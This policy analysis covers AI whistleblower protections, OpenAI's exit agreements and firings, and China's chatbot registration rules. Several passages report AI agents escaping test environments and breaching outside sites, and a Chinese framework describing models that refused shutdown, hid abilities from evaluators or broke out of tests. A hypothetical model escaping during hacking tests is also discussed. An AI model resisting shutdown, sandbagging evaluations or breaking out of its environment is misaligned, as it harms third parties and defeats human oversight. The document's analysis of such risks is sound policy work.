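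## Whistleblowers, employees and journalists

Regulators and courts can only judge what they know about, and much of what outsiders know about frontier developers comes from employees who talked to journalists. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' equity unless they promised never to criticize the company, and it dropped the threat within a week. Employees also have influence inside the companies because they are hard to replace. In 2026 their objections helped delay a release, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same influence to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

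### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that can be worth much more than their salaries. Employees earn it gradually, and once it has vested it normally belongs to them even if they leave. Vox (2024) found that OpenAI had made this conditional on silence:

1. A departing employee received an exit agreement and had a short time to sign it.
2. The agreement banned them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their life, and from admitting that the ban existed.
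3. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars" in the passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

The second ban made the first hard to detect. When a former employee said nothing about safety at OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether the employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity and that the law offered him little protection.

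OpenAI told Vox that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign exit agreements. Vox's sources thought this was a new policy. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." About a day after the article appeared, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that Altman had signed in 2023, which gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity.

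Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from the ban on criticism. This is good evidence of a constraint, because OpenAI could have dropped the terms at any time and did so only after Vox exposed them. OpenAI had never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but that matters little because the threat could keep people quiet anyway. The press coverage changed OpenAI's contracts but not its models, so the benefit for safety depended on what former employees said next.

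### What former staff said next

OpenAI still had confidentiality rules. On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, and six others signed anonymously, according to Time. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked developers to allow open criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after everything else has failed.

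Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group had called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The complaint is fair, but the signatories were arguing that they couldn't safely give those details. No frontier developer is known to have adopted all of their requests, though California's SB 53 later required large developers to set up an anonymous channel.

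In July, news broke that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. Employees had also told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Five senators then demanded information from Altman about testing and security, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The commission is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. But the claim about rushed testing reappeared a year later in the Raines' lawsuit, so a disclosure that changes nothing at first may still help a plaintiff.

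Some of the insiders repeated their claims at a Senate hearing that September. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, described the threat to employees' equity. San Francisco Public Press reports that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, told the senators that "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". Congress did not pass a law to protect whistleblowers like them.

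### The gap in whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. They protect frontier AI employees poorly, because few laws set safety standards for models. An employee may think a model could help someone build a weapon, or that the company can't control it, but be unable to name a law the company has broken.

SB 53 partly closes this gap in California. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it does so in two ways:

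- **Breaches of SB 53.** Any employee can report one, because California already protected reports of illegal conduct. For example, they could tell the state that their company was ignoring its published safety framework.
- **Legal but dangerous conduct.** Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

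The second group can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and tell the board about reports every quarter. SB 53 does not cover reports to journalists or outside safety researchers, so it would not have protected Vox's sources.

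Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished them anyway. This helps employees a lot, because a company can nearly always find another reason to fire someone. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the law's other rules, so a large developer has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

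| Law | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law |
| SB 53's addition | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Federal aviation, car and rail laws | Employees and contractors | Violations and safety hazards |
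| Proposed federal AI law | Employees and contractors | Violations, security lapses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general whistleblower law arguably protects AI workers better than California's SB 53 does. It covers contractors, who do a lot of the industry's safety testing, and it can protect workers who report a danger to a single person.

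### Did the late amendments gut SB 53?

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected every employee, contractor, director and officer. In the first week of September 2025, legislators narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested the change and got no answer.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. He said that protecting too many people might lead more of them to abuse the protection, and that developers worried about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but it seems a weak reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the attorney general, since SB 53 already exempts such reports from public-records requests. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with creating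 a secure channel and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

SB 53 probably protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, even if they turn out to be wrong. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. Harm matters mainly when an employee reports that the company has hidden an incident, because three of the four kinds of incident require it. San Francisco Public Press, by contrast, lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, except to someone who accurately predicts a catastrophe. Critics faulted Wiener for guessing "both" when a reporter asked whether the law protected warnings before harm or after it, but his guess was closer to the text than their criticism.

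SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, is a more serious problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by House Democrats that cites the New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. To get SB 53's special protection, the two would have needed reason to believe that weak monitoring could lead to a disaster that meets the threshold. They might have found it easier to argue that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. Either way, their warning doesn't seem to have changed the tests in time.

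### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect AI workers across the country who report security lapses or serious dangers, even if those dangers break no law. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with senators from both parties.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee the same day, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action since. Only one of the committee's 23 members has co-sponsored it. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill is very unlikely to pass before it expires with this Congress in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act could have protected whistleblowers instead, but its sponsors removed the protections in their June draft.

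### When employees weakened oversight

Employees do not always want more oversight. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said only that he was not "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

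The staff may have had good reasons, since the board had explained itself badly and many employees trusted Altman more than the directors. But they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. Equity, which the exit agreements used to keep former employees quiet, also gave current employees a reason to side with management. The crisis ended with changes to the board.

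### Open letters and resignations in 2026

In February 2026, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over its limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies not to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon anyway, though the letter may have contributed to the clause against surveillance that OpenAI added a few days later.

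That month a researcher quit OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could manipulate users. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for the chatbot. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's special protection probably wouldn't help the executive, because harm from erotic chats is not one of the catastrophic risks it covers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that other researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same time. None of these departures is known to have changed a model.

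The most prominent resignation came in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for measures ranging from a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence, but Republican leaders showed no urgency and the House had only four more working days before the election. Congress passed nothing in response. New York's city council invited Coxon to a hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

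Coxon may have had more effect on other developers. Days after Coxon's post, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui links this to the warnings and resignations, but also to disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments.

### Did publicity change training?

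Journalists were meanwhile finding incidents that OpenAI had not announced. Reuters reported on September 4 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. The New York Times wrote about a breach involving an Australian Medicare site on September 23, and about US government websites on September 25. That day, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing what its agents had done on federal sites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". House Democrats described a pause as still in place at the end of October.

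*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made unauthorized behavior a bigger worry.

Almost none of the laws and lawsuits against developers have affected decisions like these, about training and release. The timing suggests publicity affected the pause, but OpenAI also faced investigators, angry legislators and a real technical problem, and it has not said which mattered most. The delay to Astra is better evidence of employees' influence, since the company gave their concerns as the reason. But that influence came from inside the company, so it isn't a constraint imposed by democratic institutions.

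Researchers have this influence partly because they are scarce. Pay for the best has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, which some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting state bills, including a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. This pressure depends little on democratic institutions, and researchers at a Chinese laboratory could presumably use it too if they were equally hard to replace.

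### The October firings

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two days earlier it had signed the White House pledge, which commits developers to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak says that talking to METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face breach, was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by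 accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation. This could mean they were hiding something, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. A company needs to protect its secrets, and some of what safety researchers know would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence to settle the matter.

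*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the timing looks bad. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything awkward. SB 53 gives them little reassurance because it does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. It does not protect evaluators either.

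Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three fired employees had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. OpenAI is not known to have reversed the firings. House Democrats had no power to compel answers in October but will have it from January.

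### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

OpenAI has also put pressure on critics who never worked for it. In 2025 it used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages, including some with California legislators about SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

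OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his side in court. Those questions were reasonable, but they don't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill, which had no obvious connection to whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

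The subpoenas didn't silence either group. SB 53 became law, and in 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a nonprofit with three staff can't easily spare. Smaller critics may have decided to keep quiet without anyone knowing.

### Speed and its price

The best argument for relying on publicity is its speed. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements within a week of Vox's article, while the Senate's whistleblower bill has spent more than 18 months in committee. Journalists also don't need to show that a company broke a law, which matters when much of the dangerous conduct is legal. American reporters can publish such stories without the government's permission, which is an advantage of working in a democracy.

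The objection to relying on whistleblowers is that they have to make personal sacrifices. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, and Coxon gave up a job and equity, though after four months he had probably earned little of the equity. Most employees have families, mortgages or visas to consider, and few can expect the same job offers as a star researcher. The public hears only from those who speak out, so it can't know how many warnings it missed.

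Publicity also works better on some problems than others. Readers could immediately see what was wrong with the exit agreements, and OpenAI could fix them easily. Poor monitoring of a model in testing is harder to explain and to fix. The two OpenAI employees who noticed it took their concerns to executives rather than to a newspaper, and the public learned of their warning only after the breach.

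The objection is therefore the stronger argument on safety, because a warning has to come before the harm. It also supports better law rather than less publicity. Although legislators can't make companies listen, they can reduce the risks of speaking out, for instance by protecting both contractors and disclosures to independent evaluators.

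## China's registration and content rules

Unlike any American law, China's rules require AI developers to test a chatbot against a list of risks and get the state to accept the results before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process. However, the tests mostly cover the content of a chatbot's answers, especially on politics, and the rules largely don't cover models that a company uses only internally. If a Chinese developer's models had broken into Hugging Face, China's AI rules would probably have worked no better than California's.

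### The rules since 2022

China has no general law on AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in 2025 that it saw no rush to pass one. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia, Ng instead describes a layered system that ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship.

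| In force | Rules | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm provisions | File details of algorithms that can influence public opinion; let users turn off personalized recommendations |
| January 2023 | Deep-synthesis provisions | Label AI-made or altered media that could mislead people; verify users' identities |
| August 2023 | Generative-AI measures | Assess and register public services; keep banned content out of them |
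| September 2025 | Labelling measures | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Existing network-security duties, with higher fines |
| July 2026 | Companion measures | Assess human-like chatbots before launch; protect users from dependence |

A new article in the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks, but it adds no legal requirements for developers, as AI Safety in China noted. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million.

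The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued the newest measures, which cover AI companions, on April 10, 2026 (Jiang 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Providers must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, warn those who seem addicted, and let users leave without pressing them to stay (University of Cologne, *Regulation of AI*). They must also assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

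Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft of these measures a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on content controls. The measures address harms similar to those alleged in the American suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, but China's duties apply to every provider without a family having to sue first.

### Filing an algorithm and registering a service

English accounts often use "registration" for two different procedures.

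Filing an algorithm is mostly paperwork. The provider has ten working days after launching a service to tell the Cyberspace Administration what type of algorithm it uses and where, and to submit its own assessment of the risks. The regulator publishes part of the filing.

A provider must register a generative service before launching it to the public. The provider tests the service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial branch, and provincial and national officials review them. Officials also run some tests themselves. News reports in 2024 described them putting batches of questions, many about politics and Xi Jinping, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. The 2023 measures don't call this a licence, but it is effectively one, because a company can't launch until officials accept its application. An app that only calls a model someone else has registered goes through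 a simpler local procedure.

Both duties cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. This wording suggests that regulators were worried about those effects, and it is vague enough to include almost any public chatbot.

Registration has affected when companies release their products. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023, but opened it to everyone only on August 31, when regulators approved the first group of services.

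### Putting a chatbot through the test

The detailed requirements are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard is formally voluntary, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organizations that helped draft it.

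The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and harm to their health
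- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine.

Suppose a company wants to launch a general chatbot. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.
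2. **Write the test questions.** There must be at least 2,000, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can decide how to distribute the other 870.
3. **Test the answers.** People grade the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software does the same. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
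4. **Test the refusals.** The company prepares 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tries at least 300 of each. With 300, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.
5. **Keep checking after launch.** Staff monitor the service, update a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords every week, and revise the questions every month. The company must assess the model again after an important update.

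To pass, a chatbot has to give acceptable answers to some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't just make it refuse to discuss politics at all. The standard also directs developers to treat the safety of a model's output as a main measure of quality during training. These rules influence how companies train their models, which American law has rarely done.

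The procedure has obvious weaknesses. The company writes its own questions and grades its own answers before officials see them, and it can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models.

### Registrations and enforcement

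The number of registered services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). The latest official count, as of October 31, 2026, is 1,245 services, plus 955 applications that registered locally, according to *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026).

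The regulator accepted 133 services in September and October, or about two a day. At that rate, registration is probably not a severe obstacle for most companies. But the count doesn't show how many applicants failed, gave up or changed their models to pass, which would be much better evidence of constraint.

Fewer figures are available on enforcement. In June 2025 the regulator said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. The totals include both small apps and larger services, and it is unclear how many companies had failed to register. No leading Chinese developer is known to have lost its registration over a dangerous capability.

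Enforcement has mostly targeted ordinary abuses. In late 2025 the regulator was concentrating on problems such as AI impersonation, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules.

Sanctions in individual cases can be harsh. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators may take down an unregistered public AI service, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content. It also reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI chat service, is being criminally prosecuted over pornography that the AI generated. California's SB 53, by comparison, has no criminal penalties.

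### What counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so in a Chinese document on "AI safety" it can refer to preventing accidents, stopping hackers or protecting the state from political criticism. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

China's binding AI rules mainly protect political control, social stability and consumers. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* reports that earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on autonomous agents. AI Safety in China similarly found that the first national AI security standards addressed current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

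None of the 31 risks in the registration standard is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A chatbot that explained how to make a dangerous virus could still fail the test, because its answer might endanger national security or someone's health. But the test would be a poor safeguard. If a model answered 5% of dangerous requests at random, someone who asked 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A government may tolerate a 5% failure rate for offensive remarks, but not for instructions on making a weapon.

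The test also examines a chatbot's answers one at a time. It would not show whether a model could escape from its developer's computers, or whether it behaved differently when it recognized that it was being tested.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials do take these dangers seriously in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 writes under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The committee already warned in the 2024 edition that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer studied the 2025 edition in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and found growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control.

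The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more specific and describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches OpenAI's breach, though the framework does not name the company. It also warns that agents may launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people can control.

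Developers have no legal obligation to follow this advice, but the framework gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026). That could matter a lot in China, where a company has good reason to satisfy its regulator even without a written duty. The effect could be very small if regulators have other priorities, and the framework itself makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

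Official concern about the worst risks has been uneven. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. By September 2026 the regulator was flagging loss of control and biological risks, according to a headline in AI Safety in China.

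Voluntary guidance could still become stricter rules. The registration standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, and officials now have similar plans for agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If regulators made tests of these measures a condition of registration, China would have a binding rule on some frontier risks, which it now lacks.

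### A Chinese model that escapes during testing

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack, and the model escapes and breaks into another Chinese company.

The generative-AI measures would not apply, because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China and explicitly exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The developer would not yet have had to register or test the model. The registration standard has the same limit, because it defines a generative AI service as one offered "to the public". The standard also requires developers to separate their training systems from the ones that run the model, but this rule is meant to prevent data leaks and would not necessarily contain a model that can hack.

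The rules on AI companions have a similar gap. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft excluded companies' internal use and products for users overseas.

Ethics review might come closer to preventing the attack, because a committee could question a dangerous experiment before it began. China already requires some AI research to go through an ethics committee, and several regulators jointly issued new measures on AI ethics review in March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. But the developer usually sets up the committee itself, so the review is a fairly weak outside check.

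After the attack, more general laws would apply. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits breaking into other people's networks, and since November 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. However, this duty falls mainly on the company whose network is damaged, and a small breach might not count as serious. Criminal hacking charges would also be difficult, because prosecutors normally have to show intent, and nobody told the model to attack that company.

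Chinese officials could also summon the developer's executives and tell them to stop, without first settling which rule the company had broken. If officials cared about the incident, they could probably change what the developer did within days. The US government acted about as quickly in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The written rules on AI would have contributed little to the outcome in either country.

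### How Chinese and American law compare

| | China's registration rules | California's SB 53 | Federal review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing and official acceptance | Published safety framework and model report | Voluntary government access |
| Main subject | Political content, social stability and consumer harm | Catastrophic risk | Cyberattack capabilities |
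| Internal use | Exempt | Confidential risk summaries and some incident reports | Hardly covered |
| What the public can see | Which services have registered | Frameworks and model reports | Almost nothing |
| Main sanction | No launch, or removal of the service | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

China restricts its developers more tightly than the United States does before they release a chatbot. An American company can launch one without government permission, unless officials intervene as they did in 2026. California, however, has stronger rules on catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes binding rules at least as strong as SB 53 as a step China has yet to take, and rates all of China's frontier companies below even xAI on safety and transparency.

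Open models are harder for the Chinese system to control. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which people abroad can download and run without a registered service. The third edition of the framework recognizes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't fix every copy. China introduced export controls on AI in 2026, but AI Safety in China concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

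Some Chinese developers have taken precautions anyway. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company said it wanted to limit misuse. No Chinese rule is known to have required the change, so it seems to reflect Moonshot's own caution more than China's regulation.

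### Does enforcement bend to industrial policy?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the Chinese system is less strict than it looks. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Zhang argues that the rules give the public little protection and mostly signal to the industry that the government supports its growth. The state invests in AI companies, buys from them and supplies them with data and computing power, so it has a lot to lose from regulating them harshly. Zhang expects this leniency to help Chinese companies in the short term, but warns that it could allow accidents or even disasters.

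The history of the 2023 measures supports this. The first draft, in April, required providers to ensure that their training data and chatbots' answers were accurate, and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, in July, mostly asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, dropped those fines and added the exemption for AI that companies don't offer to the public. That exemption would protect the developer in the example above. Three years later, regulators also softened the companion rules, removing duties that the industry would have found hard to meet, according to AI Safety in China.

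But the same regulators don't simply give companies what they want. They strengthened the companion rules' protections for children, and they delayed public access to Ernie Bot when China was anxious to catch up with ChatGPT. Zhang's argument is strongest if enforcement depends on the subject. The state seems willing to slow companies down over political content and harm to children, but much less willing over risks that might never materialize. Frontier safety is in the second category, or at least it was until recently.

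China's regulation of AI developers could tighten quickly. In April 2021, after years of fairly relaxed regulation, China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. If the government became frightened of AI, it could treat a frontier developer the same way.

### Who can challenge the state?

Chinese citizens have some protection against AI companies. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on deepfakes, cloned voices and false information (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). A provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its AI has produced content that violates their rights. People can also ask for fast protection when the harm would be serious and irreversible.

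People in China have much less recourse against the government. Chinese law allows them to sue officials, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and so do the regulators and most of the press. If the Cyberspace Administration ignored a dangerous developer, voters could not replace the officials responsible, and a group like the Midas Project would take a serious risk by campaigning against them.

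China Media Project notes that the Party's political goals also seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. When regulators fined Alibaba, it responded with an open letter of gratitude. In the US, by contrast, Anthropic sued the Pentagon twice and won one of the cases.

A company's inability to resist the state can help safety if the state's aims are good. China could stop a dangerous training run without waiting for a court ruling. But it could also order a developer to remove a safeguard, and the developer would have nowhere to appeal.

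Chinese developers are also harder to judge from outside because China lacks independent institutions. Chinese officials could keep an incident like OpenAI's breach secret, so the absence of a well-known Chinese case is only weak evidence that none has happened.
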